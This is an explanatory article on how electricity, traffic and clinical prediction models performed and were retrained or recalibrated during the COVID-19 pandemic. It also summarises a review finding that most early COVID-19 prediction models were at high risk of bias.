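In 9 of the 13 groups, the best method made larger errors before the pandemic than in any later period. Prabowo and colleagues conclude that lockdowns were easier to forecast when models kept learning, because consumption varied less. The choice of units may also explain the difference, since errors in kilowatt-hours tend to shrink when consumption does. Percentage errors would have accounted for this. Another possible reason is that the updated models had learned from more data by the time lockdown came.

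### Adding data on where people are

All the French repairs adjust the model after consumption has changed. Another approach is to add an input that tracks the cause of the change, such as how much people move around. If the relationship between movement and consumption is stable, a lockdown becomes covariate shift, and the model can forecast consumption without new coefficients.

Prabowo and colleagues added counts from 42 pedestrian sensors in Melbourne, which improved the best forecast for 5 of the 13 groups of buildings, usually by between 3% and 23%. For the buildings in the table above, the counts improved FSNet's forecasts, but before lockdown, adding temperature as well made them worse than using past consumption alone. A network with more inputs more easily finds coincidental patterns in a short record.

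*Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) used both mobility data and counts of COVID-19 cases, and reported that both were useful. It also proposed training on extra copies of weekends from before the stay-at-home orders, because people at home on a Sunday behave like people at home under lockdown. This resembles the French Saturday forecast, but the network learns from weekends instead of assuming that every day is one.

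Mobility data have limits in day-ahead forecasting. The next day's movement is unknown, so the model has to use an older figure or a separate forecast of movement. Before 2020 there was also no record of weekdays on which most people stayed at home, so the model has to learn the effect of such days from weekends, other places or the first weeks of lockdown. An earlier study cited by Obst and colleagues made up for this lack of data by training one network on several regions at once.

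### A competition on post-COVID demand

Researchers usually test their own methods on data they choose. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes an open competition that gave a more independent comparison. It was run through IEEE DataPort, a data-sharing site for engineers. Teams had to forecast the hourly consumption of an undisclosed city 16 to 40 hours ahead, for 30 days in January and February 2021. The organisers released the data one day at a time, so no team could see the answers in advance. Of the 239 people or groups who registered, 37 entered and 20 finished.

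The benchmark, which needed no training, copied demand from the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). On the leaderboard Farrokhabadi published in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the winners had an average error of 10.8 MW and the benchmark 15.5 MW, or roughly 1% and 1.4% of the city's average demand of about 1,100 MW. Ten of the 20 teams did worse than the benchmark, and only nine beat it by a margin that chance was unlikely to explain.

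All the leading teams used recent data to update or retrain their models. Three of the top four combined many forecasts, weighting each by its recent accuracy. Florian Ziel, who came third, describes one such combination in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021).

Two of the researchers from the French study, de Vilmarest and Goude, won the competition. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) reports how four types of model performed under different kinds of adaptation. The table gives the models' average errors in MW over the 30 days. The autoregressive model uses only past consumption, and the frozen models learned only from data before 2020. All the models also received a small correction based on their most recent errors.

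| Adaptation | Autoregressive | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| No drift, declared break | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| With drift | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| With drift, declared break | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| With strong drift | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Automatic drift | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

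Declaring a break, which had helped so much in France, made three of the four models much worse when the filter had no drift. The additive model's error rose from 17.0 to 28.4 MW. The paper doesn't explain this, but the dates suggest a reason. The declared break was on 1 March 2020, and the test took place the following winter. A filter that discounts everything before March 2020 loses most of its information about earlier winters, and without drift it then gives data from the spring lockdown as much weight as data from the past week. The French test covered only the weeks just after the break, too soon for either problem to appear.

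The strong-drift filter did best for most of the models, but de Vilmarest and Goude had to set its drift using data from 2020. Their VIKING method, shown in the last row, instead estimates the amount of drift from the data as it goes. It came within 0.3 MW of the strong-drift filter for every model, and nobody had to declare a break.

Daily retraining alone helped little. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 15.0 MW when retrained every day on all available data, barely better than copying demand from the last similar day. Most of its training data still came from before the pandemic, and retraining gave old and new records the same weight.

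Farrokhabadi and colleagues doubt that the results would carry over to the first days of a new crisis, because the teams had months of pandemic data to train on. They also point out that a large mixture is hard to maintain, since every model in it needs computing time and staff attention. The winners started with 72 forecasts and found that using too many made the mixture worse.

Other researchers have since tested new methods on the competition's data. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) also applies its method to the later energy crisis, a second sudden change in electricity use.

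### Correcting forecasts by hand

Experts at French electricity companies corrected the model's forecasts without waiting for new algorithms. Obst and colleagues say that errors of around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown made these corrections necessary, but they don't say how large the corrections were or how accurate the corrected forecasts were. The 4.83% in their table is therefore the error of the uncorrected model, and the forecasts that the companies used were probably better.

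The competition provides a rare measurement of the effect of manual changes to a forecasting procedure. De Vilmarest and Goude changed theirs repeatedly during the 30 days. On 1 February they began averaging their mixture with two other forecasts. One of these was close to the naive benchmark, and they removed it two days later because it was making their predictions worse. On 8 February they relied on a single model that had performed much better than the others over the previous week. The next day they went back to combining several.

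Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first procedure unchanged. They concluded that they had focused too much on the most recent results and "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness". The difference was only about 3%, over a single month, and the first version contained a bug that they were right to fix.

They also noticed that their models had overestimated demand on 5 February in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a local holiday, and cut that day's midday forecast by about 3.8%. A week later they adjusted the recorded consumption for 5 February so that the unusual day wouldn't distort the forecast for 12 February, which used the load a week earlier as an input. They don't report how much this helped.

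Experts are more useful for supplying information that isn't in the data than for choosing between models based on a few good days, because the mixture already makes that choice with more data. Someone had to enter the start date of lockdown into the French filter, notice that Italy was a week ahead, and suggest that weekday demand would look like Saturday demand. Those three decisions account for much of the improvement in the first month.

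### Google's traffic predictions

Instacart shortened its training window, and Google Maps made a similar change, but Google published much less about the results. Google Maps predicts travel times by combining live traffic with historical patterns for each road. Lau (2020), a product manager at Google, wrote in *Google Maps 101* that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns started. Google then updated its models to prioritise patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

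Suppose cars on a road normally average 20 miles an hour at 5 p.m. and lockdown raises this to 40. Four weeks later, the average over the past 17 weeks is still only about 25 miles an hour, so a prediction based on it would give 24 minutes for a ten-mile trip that takes 15. A four-week average would be right. But if traffic returns to normal after eight weeks of lockdown, then two weeks later the four-week average is 30 miles an hour and the 17-week average is about 29, and both are too high. A two-week average would be right, but it would include only ten weekday rush hours, so one accident could distort it.

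The example leaves out live traffic data. These data reduce the error for a trip that starts now, but they help less in predicting road conditions 50 minutes ahead.

Lau says that Google's predictions had been consistently accurate for more than 97% of trips, but gives no figure for the first weeks of lockdown or for the effect of the shorter history. The technical paper on the system, *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (2021), doesn't give these figures either. It uses a 17-week average as one baseline, but it tests the system in regions where the pandemic had changed traffic least, to measure performance under normal conditions.

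## Clinical risk models: deciding whether to retrain

Most clinical risk models predict uncommon events, so a hospital that retrains soon after a sudden change has few of the cases it needs. At a university hospital in Munich, 22 patients died after surgery during the first wave, and anyone updating a model of surgical deaths would have had only those cases to learn from. French electricity forecasters, by contrast, got a new outcome every half hour and could correct their models daily. A hospital that retrains early also risks fitting the model to conditions that are about to reverse.

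### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) tested what such an update would have done in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*. They used each patient's first operation, excluding heart surgery, between June 2014 and October 2021, and predicted death from information that staff had before the operation. The records contained more than 12,000 possible inputs, including age, blood results, surgical codes and the number of units of blood ordered.

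The researchers built two kinds of model, a neural network and XGBoost, which grows many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors the earlier trees left. They trained three versions of each, using data up to March 2020, up to May 2020 (which adds the first wave) and up to October 2021. The table gives the AUROC of the first two versions, labelled "old" and "retrained".

| Period | Patients | Deaths | Trees, old | Trees, retrained | Network, old | Network, retrained |
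|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 – March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| First wave, April – May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | – | 0.914 | – |
| June – September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.747 |
| Second wave, October 2020 – May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
| June – October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.884 |

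The scores in the top row come from patients the researchers held out of training. For the retrained models, these patients include some from the first wave.

Surgical patients in April and May 2020 were sicker than usual. Emergencies rose from 18.0% of cases to 22.8%. Among patients whose general health the anaesthetist had graded, the share with severe disease rose from 19.9% to 26.2%. The AUPR of the old tree model fell from 0.144 to 0.074, and that of the old neural network fell from 0.187 to 0.074. Deaths rose slightly, from 0.8% of patients to 1.0%, but a higher death rate would have raised AUPR a little, so it can't explain the fall.

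The main harm from using the old trees was extra false alarms. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, the model flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died (77%), compared with 72% before the pandemic. But it also flagged 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3%. Among the 2,229 survivors, that meant about 236 false alarms instead of the 163 expected at the earlier rate, or roughly one more a day.

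The old trees then recovered without retraining. Their AUPR was back to 0.150 between June and September 2020, and by the second wave their AUROC was close to its old level. The old network's AUPR also recovered, but its AUROC kept fluctuating.

### Whether the first wave spoiled the retrained models

Between June and September, the retrained trees scored 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the old ones. The retrained network scored 0.747, compared with 0.907 for the old one. Andonov and colleagues conclude that retraining can make predictions worse when a change is temporary, and that hospitals should avoid retraining too early.

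The explanation is plausible in general, but the first wave supplied only about 2% of the data for the retrained Munich models. Suppose 10% of patients of a certain kind normally die after surgery, and 20% died during the wave. A model that weighted all records equally would estimate 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 10.2%, which is too close to the old estimate to help during the wave or do harm afterwards. If the wave's records carried half the total weight, the estimate would be 15%, five points too low during the wave and five too high afterwards. Retraining on temporary conditions is dangerous when the new records carry a lot of weight.

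The retrained network was also worse even before testing on patients from after the wave. On its own held-back patients, about 98% of whom came from before the pandemic, it scored 0.877, against 0.942 for the old network. The version trained on the whole period scored only 0.885. Andonov and colleagues ran a new search for the best settings each time they trained, and the searches seem to have produced very different models. The old trees used 587 inputs, the retrained ones 275 and the whole-period ones 923. Comparing one old model with one retrained model therefore mixes the effect of the first-wave data with chance differences between searches.

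Andonov and colleagues also probably scored the old and retrained trees on different patients for June to September, and the retrained trees on very few deaths. They report that the retrained trees caught 46.2% of deaths in those months. That is impossible with 61 deaths, since 28 would be 45.9% and 29 would be 47.5%, but it fits 6 of 13. Their other figures for the retrained trees in that period suggest about 1,270 patients, roughly a fifth of the total. The old trees' 67.2% fits 41 of all 61 deaths.

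With so few deaths, AUPR depends heavily on chance. If the patient with the highest score is one of 13 who die, that patient alone adds 1/13, or 0.077, to the AUPR, which is more than the retrained trees' entire AUPR for the period (0.052). The retrained network's AUROC has a published uncertainty range of 0.608 to 0.887, which overlaps the old network's range.

The second-wave column has a similar oddity. The retrained trees' 75.3% can't be a share of 125 deaths, but it matches 140 of the 186 deaths from June 2020 to May 2021. If it was calculated from those 186 deaths, the trees' good score of 0.942 covers the same months in which they supposedly did badly.

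The Munich data show that the old trees recovered without retraining and that retraining brought no visible gain, but they don't show that early retraining harmed the models. Even in the second wave, when experience of the first might have helped, the retrained trees scored 0.942 and the old ones 0.944. A fairer test would train each version many times from different random starting points, with and without the first-wave months, and score them all on the same later patients.

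### 649 models and the same 22 deaths

In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (2024), Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, from the same group, asked whether a hospital could make such a model robust in advance. They used AutoML, software that builds and tunes many models automatically, to train 269 models on 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019. They then compared two test periods, January to March 2020 (49 deaths) and the first wave (22 deaths).

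The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07. Deaths made up 1.0% of patients in both periods, so the death rate can't explain the fall. Slow ageing of the models can't explain it either, because the second period immediately followed the first. This makes it more likely that the first wave worsened the models' performance. However, all 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement across 269 separate hospitals would be.

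The researchers built another 380 models with three protective measures: giving older data less weight, using only the last six months of 2019, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None prevented the fall, which isn't surprising because all three used only pre-pandemic records.

The test of weighting may also be flawed. Kagerbauer and colleagues describe multiplying the input values by a factor that rises from almost zero in 2014 to 1 at the end of 2019. If they did exactly that, an 80-year-old operated on halfway through that period would have entered the data as a 40-year-old. That would distort old records instead of reducing their influence.

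### A cancer model that missed more deaths

Extra false alarms are easier to notice than missing alerts. Conversation Connect, a model that a large American cancer centre uses to estimate the risk that an outpatient will die within 180 days, failed by raising too few alerts. Since January 2019 it has prompted doctors to consider a conversation about end-of-life wishes when the estimated risk is 10% or more.

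The preprint *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. The mortality model missed 41.0% of deaths before the pandemic and 57.5% between June and December 2020. The overall death rate was similar in both periods, but the share of appointments the model rated high-risk fell from 34.7% to 28.2%.

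The model draws on 159 items in each patient's record from the previous six months, and during the pandemic the records contained less data. The share of appointments with no earlier blood tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the share conducted by telemedicine rose from almost zero to 26.4%. In the later period the average estimated risk was 1.5% for patients without blood tests and 14.0% for those with them. Before 2020 a missing blood test probably often meant that a doctor had seen no need for one, but during the pandemic it could mean that the patient had stayed at home.

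The extra appointments without blood tests explain only part of the fall in the flagged share from 34.7% to 28.2%. Even if the model never flagged a patient without blood tests, those appointments would have lowered the share only to about 32%. Some patients may have had fewer tests instead of none, which would also have lowered their scores.

Parikh and colleagues used the share of deaths that the model missed as their main measure. AUROC could have hidden the increase in missed deaths. Suppose a model gives a 12% risk to everyone who will die and 5% to everyone else. With a threshold of 10%, it flags everyone who will die. If records with less data lower every score by three percentage points, those who will die score 9% and the model flags none of them. It still ranks them above everyone else, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 in both cases.

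Michigan's nurses had complained about sepsis alerts, but nobody was likely to complain about missing prompts. The outcomes also came too late to serve as a warning, since the 180-day period for patients seen in May 2020 ended in November.

The loss of performance varied by type of patient. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* reports that another cancer mortality model's AUROC for its patients as a whole fell in late spring 2020 and rose again that summer. Among patients with metastatic solid tumours, its monthly performance fluctuated without a clear pattern, perhaps because that group had changed little.

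### Models that lost little

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found no significant fall in AUROC for any of six models predicting acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals. The researchers, most of them at the software company Dedalus HealthCare, trained the models on data up to 2017 at a community hospital and up to 2018 at a heart and diabetes centre, then tested them on every later year through 2021.

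The AUROC for kidney injury at the community hospital was 0.904 in 2019, 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. The AUROC for sepsis at the heart centre rose slightly, from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 in 2021.

These figures don't rule out poor performance in spring 2020. A two-month drop, when hospitals had fewer patients, would barely change an average for the whole year. The researchers also scored each patient at the end of the stay and identified sepsis from discharge codes, which don't record when it began, so an alert raised after doctors had started treatment would count as a success. At Michigan, excluding such late predictions cut the sepsis model's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.62.

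The AUROC of the community hospital's sepsis model stayed steady, but the share of stays it flagged rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. The share of patients with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record.

The models were as useful to doctors as before, according to a method called decision curve analysis. It counts the cases a model catches and subtracts the false alarms, each multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the alert threshold. The sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so each false alarm cancels 0.0267/0.9733, or about 1/36, of a caught case. Between 2018 and 2021 the model's alerts rose by 53 per 1,000 stays. Even if all of these were false, they would cancel only about one and a half of the 17 or so sepsis cases. The method can therefore show almost no change while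 nurses answer 45% more alerts. A hospital short of staff may not be willing to answer 36 false alarms to catch one more case.

Calibration did shift at that hospital for sepsis and delirium, mainly at the higher predicted risks, but not for kidney injury. The researchers think the labels may explain this difference. They defined kidney injury by laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium by how staff coded the stay, which can change over time.

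Performance losses also appear small in a more recent study, *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, which describes a model that predicts death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis. On patients from a later period, the model had an AUROC of 0.840 and stayed calibrated without adjustment. It uses only information available at diagnosis, so it may depend less than Conversation Connect on how often patients visit the hospital.

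### Blood tests in Linz

The strongest case for frequent retraining comes from a hospital in Linz, Austria. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) tried to diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests, using PCR results as the ground truth. Of their 127,115 samples, 1,573 were positive. Most of the negative samples dated from 2019, before the virus was found in Austria.

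The table shows how XGBoost scored as the test came closer to real use.

| How the researchers tested the model | Positive samples in the test | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all patients, 2019 and 2020 | 1.2% | 0.963 | 0.556 |
| Random sample of patients tested for COVID-19 in 2020 | 8.2% | 0.917 | 0.622 |
| Trained up to October 2020, tested on November and December | 31.6% | 0.814 | 0.708 |

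The first test is too easy, because patients from 2019 differ from suspected COVID-19 cases in many ways unrelated to the virus. The second still mixes past and future data. Only the third resembles what a hospital would have experienced, and its AUROC is by far the lowest. AUPR moves in the opposite direction because positive samples became far more common, so anyone who followed it alone would have thought the model was improving. Random guessing would have scored an AUPR of 0.012 in the first test and 0.316 in the third.

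In an earlier version of the study, the preprint *Machine Learning based COVID-19 Diagnosis from Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2021) found that the AUROC fell as the interval between retrainings grew from one month to seven. They also tried weighting samples by recency, giving those from the latest month a weight of 3, those from the month before a weight of 2, and those from 2019 a weight of 0.01. On data from November and December 2020, this raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.812.

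The gain from weighting is statistically significant but doubtful. In the main experiment of the same preprint, XGBoost without recency weights scored 0.814 on the same two months, so two ordinary versions of the model differed by at least as much as weighting improved the score. The evidence for frequent retraining is stronger than the evidence for this weighting.

Contrary to the advice from Munich, Roland and colleagues recommend frequent retraining, but they worked in nearly opposite circumstances. They matched each blood sample with a PCR test from within 48 hours, whereas Conversation Connect's outcomes took six months. They had 785 positive cases in November and December alone. Conditions also never returned to an earlier state that an old model would have fitted, because the disease was new and the hospital's testing policy kept changing. Retraining would still have required the hospital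 to keep giving some patients PCR tests to provide fresh outcomes.

### Leave alone, adjust, recalibrate or retrain

Leaving a model alone makes sense when the change looks temporary and the model still ranks patients well. The Munich trees are the best example. But nobody in April 2020 knew that surgery would be nearly normal by the summer, and the cancer model was still missing more deaths at the end of the year. A hospital that waits needs a way to tell if that was a mistake, and the number of patients flagged is the quickest measure available.

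Moving the threshold is the fastest fix, since it requires no new outcome data if the main concern is workload. The Munich hospital could have raised its threshold until the model flagged the usual share of patients. If the extra alerts were for patients who really were sicker, the higher threshold would have missed some deaths. Conversation Connect needed to lower its threshold from 10%. That would have caught patients with less complete records, but hardly any of those with no blood tests, whose average score was 1.5%. A threshold low enough to reach them would have flagged a large share of everyone else. Ordering the missing tests would probably have helped them more.

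Recalibration changes the predicted risks but leaves the order of patients as it was. In the method that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used, called Platt scaling, the hospital fits just two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. If deaths are twice as common as predicted and the risks are small, b can stay at 1 and a can be set to double the odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, and doubling them gives 2/9, or a risk of 18%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that recalibration may be enough when the predicted risks have become too high or too low but the model still ranks patients as well as before. Recalibration can't repair a ranking, and if only the coding has changed, it will fit the model to the new coding habits.

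Fitting two numbers requires far fewer outcomes than fitting hundreds of inputs, but 22 deaths are still too few. At the old death rate, the Munich hospital would have expected 18 or 19 deaths among its first-wave patients. A count of 22 is compatible with a true average between 14 and 33, so the hospital couldn't have known whether to raise the predicted risks, lower them or leave them unchanged. With 100 deaths, the uncertainty shrinks to about 20% either way, but the hospital didn't reach that number until around the beginning of November 2020, seven months after the first wave began.

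Full retraining needs the most outcome data and suits concept drift that looks likely to last. A hospital that retrains has to decide whether to include the unusual months. The choice hardly matters if those months make up 2% of the records and all records have equal weight, but it matters a great deal if the training window is short or recent records are weighted more heavily. Excluding the months protects the model if those conditions never return or if the outcomes recorded then were unreliable, as with loans on payment holidays. But the months are also the only evidence about such conditions, which can return quickly, as in Munich, where a second wave began within five months.

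Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and updated models side by side for a while and comparing the results. This advice holds up even though their evidence against early retraining doesn't, because the hospital doesn't have to guess whether the change will last. The comparison is slow, however. Munich had about 15 surgical deaths a month, and at a given threshold, only the cases on which the models disagree, whether deaths or false alarms, help the hospital choose between them.

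## COVID-19 prediction models: building and checking a new model in an emergency

The Munich hospital could consider keeping its old model of surgical deaths, but no earlier model existed for COVID-19. In early 2020, doctors needed to know which feverish people arriving at hospital had the disease, and which of those would soon need a ventilator. Researchers in many countries built models to answer both questions, usually from the records of a few hundred patients.

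### A review with four updates

In March 2020 an international group led from Maastricht and Leuven began checking these models as they appeared. Their paper, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), is a living systematic review. This means that reviewers search for every study on a question by a fixed procedure, judge each one by the same rules, and repeat the search as new work comes out. Two reviewers independently extracted the data from each study, and from the second update onward a text-analysis tool did the first sorting of titles.

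| Search ended | Models or validations found | At low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2020 | 31 | 0 |
| 5 May 2020 | 145 | 0 |
| 1 July 2020 | 232 | 0 |
| 17 February 2021 | 731 | 29 of the 606 assessed |

A study is at high risk of bias if its methods probably make the reported accuracy misleading. In the July 2020 search, Wynants and colleagues found 118 models for diagnosing COVID-19 or its severity, 75 of them based on medical images, and 107 for predicting what would happen to people who had it. The last update assessed only the prognostic models, which predict the course of the disease or who is at risk of it, because testing became widely available after the summer of 2020 and doctors had less need for diagnostic models.

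The final count of 606 contains 381 new models and 225 external validations, which are tests of a finished model on people whose data were not used to build it. The count is often misread as 606 different models, but a model that three other groups tested appears in it four times. The reviewers rated 545 entries at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the 29 were new models, and the other 22 were external validations from a single study of 411 patients in London.

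### What PROBAST checks

The ratings follow PROBAST, a tool that specialists in prediction research published in 2019. It divides a study into four domains and gives reviewers a list of questions about each. A study rated high-risk in any one domain is rated high-risk overall.

| Domain | Typical fault in the COVID-19 studies | Entries at high risk (of 606) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Leaving out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended | 107 |
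| Predictors | Using measurements that doctors would not have had when they needed the prediction | 27 |
| Outcome | Predicting admission for another lung infection in place of COVID-19 | 106 |
| Analysis | Fitting a model to too few deaths, or never checking its calibration | 530 |

As an example of the first fault, suppose a hospital admits 100 patients in March. When researchers collect their data, 12 have died, 28 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. If the researchers drop the 60 because their outcomes are unknown, the death rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If six of the 60 later die, the true rate is 18%. A model fitted to the 40 finished cases will predict too many deaths, and its data will come mostly from people who died or recovered quickly. Wynants and colleagues recommend fixing a period in advance, such as 30 days, and using methods that can handle patients whose outcomes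 aren't yet known.

A well-known early model from Wuhan has the second fault. Yan and colleagues built a small decision tree that predicted death from three blood measurements, and they took those measurements from the last sample on record. The last sample from a dying patient is often taken shortly before death, when the blood results are very abnormal. Doctors need the prediction at admission. When researchers in London applied the tree to admission samples, its AUROC was 0.58, not far from guessing. (One of the three measurements was missing for more than half of the London patients, so the researchers had to estimate it, which may have cost the tree some accuracy too.)

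Eight of the 13 models meant for the general population had the third fault. Some researchers had no COVID-19 cases, so they trained their models on data about similar illnesses, such as American insurance claims from 2015 and 2016 for influenza or pneumonia admissions. They had to assume that COVID-19 would endanger the same people to the same degree, which nobody knew at the time.

Most of the weaknesses were in the analysis domain. For 151 entries, the reviewers rated every domain except analysis as low-risk, meaning that data collection and design were adequate and a better statistical analysis would have been enough to avoid the problem. The most common faults were a sample that was too small (408 entries) and incomplete or unsuitable evaluation of accuracy (338). In 290 entries, the researchers handled missing data badly, often by dropping every patient with a gap in the record, and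 96 had no validation of any kind. Only about a quarter included a calibration plot.

Developers did not publish the underlying equations for 262 of the 381 new models, so hospitals couldn't easily repair them. About 160 models were available in a form doctors could use, such as a web calculator or a scoring chart, but the reviewers advised against routine use of most of them until somebody had tested them on other patients.

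### Why a few deaths make a model look good

If a hospital holds 50 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about six patients, three of whom died, there is about an 80% chance that at least one fact will perfectly separate the dead from the survivors. Each fact might be something like whether the patient's house number is even, with yes and no equally likely. A fact separates the groups perfectly if all three patients who died have one answer and all three survivors have the other. Two of the 64 possible patterns of six answers do this, so the chance for any one fact is 1 in 32. A computer searching for good predictors will find the fact that fits and calculate an AUROC of 1, but that fact will predict deaths among new patients no better than chance.

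This is called overfitting. It shrinks as the number of patients grows, but it was still present at the sizes typical of these studies. The median new model in the review was built from 414 patients, and the median number who had the outcome was 74. If a model were fitted to that many patients using 20 inputs unrelated to the outcome, its AUROC on those same patients would be about 0.66, although its true value is 0.5. (This is a rough calculation, which treats the inputs as independent and normally distributed.) With 5,600 patients, 1,000 of whom had the outcome, the AUROC would be about 0.54.

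Researchers can use bootstrapping to correct a model's measured performance for overfitting. They draw random samples from their own patients, rebuild the model on each sample, and measure how much better it performs on that sample than on the full set of patients. They then subtract the average difference from the original model's measured performance. The correction works only if they repeat every model-building step for each sample, including the choice of inputs. In 250 of the 606 entries, researchers had not properly dealt with overfitting.

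Even when done correctly, bootstrapping can only remove the optimism in a model's estimated performance that comes from chance. Xie and colleagues built a mortality model from patients in China and reported an AUROC of 0.89, or 0.88 after bootstrap correction. The model's AUROC later averaged 0.75 across hospitals in several countries. The correction couldn't allow for differences between the Chinese patients and those elsewhere.

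The review reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies at low risk of bias and 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations at low risk. For a similar reason, the gap between these ranges does not show how much performance a model loses on new patients, because the ranges describe mostly different models. Four of the seven models in the first group cover the general population, where it is fairly easy to rank an 85-year-old above a 20-year-old. The validations all concern people already ill enough to be in hospital, who are harder to rank by risk.

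### Twenty-two models in one London hospital

Those 22 validations all come from one study, which is the most useful test of the early models. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) rebuilt every model they could from the published descriptions of those in the living review up to 5 May 2020. They had to leave out models with unpublished formulas and those that needed CT scans or other tests the hospital didn't do routinely. Of the remaining 22, 17 were new and five were older scores for sepsis, pneumonia or general deterioration.

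They then applied all 22 models to the 411 adults admitted with COVID-19 to University College Hospital between 1 February and 30 April 2020. Of these patients, 180 deteriorated, meaning that they died (115 patients) or needed help with breathing beyond ordinary oxygen. The researchers also tested a few single measurements as predictors.

| Model or measurement | Predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, a British early-warning score from before the pandemic | Deterioration within a day | 0.78 |
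| Carr | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 |
| Oxygen level at admission, alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 |
| Xie | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| REMS, an older emergency-department score | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Age, alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Yan | Death in hospital | 0.58 |
| Ji | Deterioration within 10 days | 0.56 |

The best new models predicted about as well as a patient's blood oxygen level or age alone. Gupta, Marks and colleagues also compared net benefit, the measure used by the German hospitals' researchers, which weighs cases caught against false alarms. They found that none of the 22 models was consistently better than the best single measurement. To make the comparison fair, they had first recalibrated both the models and the single measurements to their own hospital's patients.

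Without that step, the predicted risks were inaccurate. The worst model, by Huang and colleagues, overestimated risk so much that its predicted odds needed dividing by about 70. Part of that gap arose because Huang's model predicted "severe" illness, defined by fast breathing or a low oxygen level, while the London researchers counted patients who needed ventilatory support or died, which is rarer.

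The study tested the 22 models at one hospital during one wave, which is limited evidence for judging them. The intervals around most of the scores extend about 0.05 on either side, so the study can't show that a model scoring 0.78 is better than one scoring 0.76. It provides much stronger evidence against the claims in the models' original papers. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, a review of 71 studies from the first wave, found that all of them reported very good to outstanding accuracy on their own patients.

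Age predicted death well partly because older people with COVID-19 were less likely to go to intensive care. A doctor deciding who should get an intensive-care bed wants to know who would benefit from it, and ranking patients by risk of death, whether by a model or by age alone, doesn't show that.

### What the 4C models did differently

The ISARIC4C consortium, which built the strongest British models, had far more data, collected on a standard form from 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, used 35,463 patients to build the 4C Mortality Score and another 22,361 to test it. The score ranges from 0 to 21 points, based on eight facts available at admission, including age, oxygen level, breathing rate and two blood tests. Its AUROC was 0.79 in the first group of patients and 0.77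 in the second.

A second model predicts deterioration. Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised*, had 74,944 patients, of whom 31,924 deteriorated, against 74 outcomes in the median study. Rishi Gupta had led the test of the 22 models, and the new study's methods respond to nearly every fault that reviewers had been finding:

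- The team listed the candidate inputs in advance, from earlier scores and published findings, and kept only those recorded for at least 60% of patients.
- They left measurements such as age as continuous numbers. Many earlier models had cut them into "over 65" and "under 65", which treats a 66-year-old like a 90-year-old.
- They filled gaps in the records with several plausible estimates each, so that nobody dropped out because of a missing blood test.
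- They kept patients who were still in hospital at the end and counted them as not having deteriorated. This can be slightly wrong, but the team had waited at least four weeks and most deterioration happens early.
- They published the full formula.

While building the model, the team also fitted it to seven of eight National Health Service regions and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each region had served as the test. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. They then applied the model to 8,239 patients in London, which they had left out of this process. The AUROC there was 0.77, and the predicted risks matched the observed rates almost exactly.

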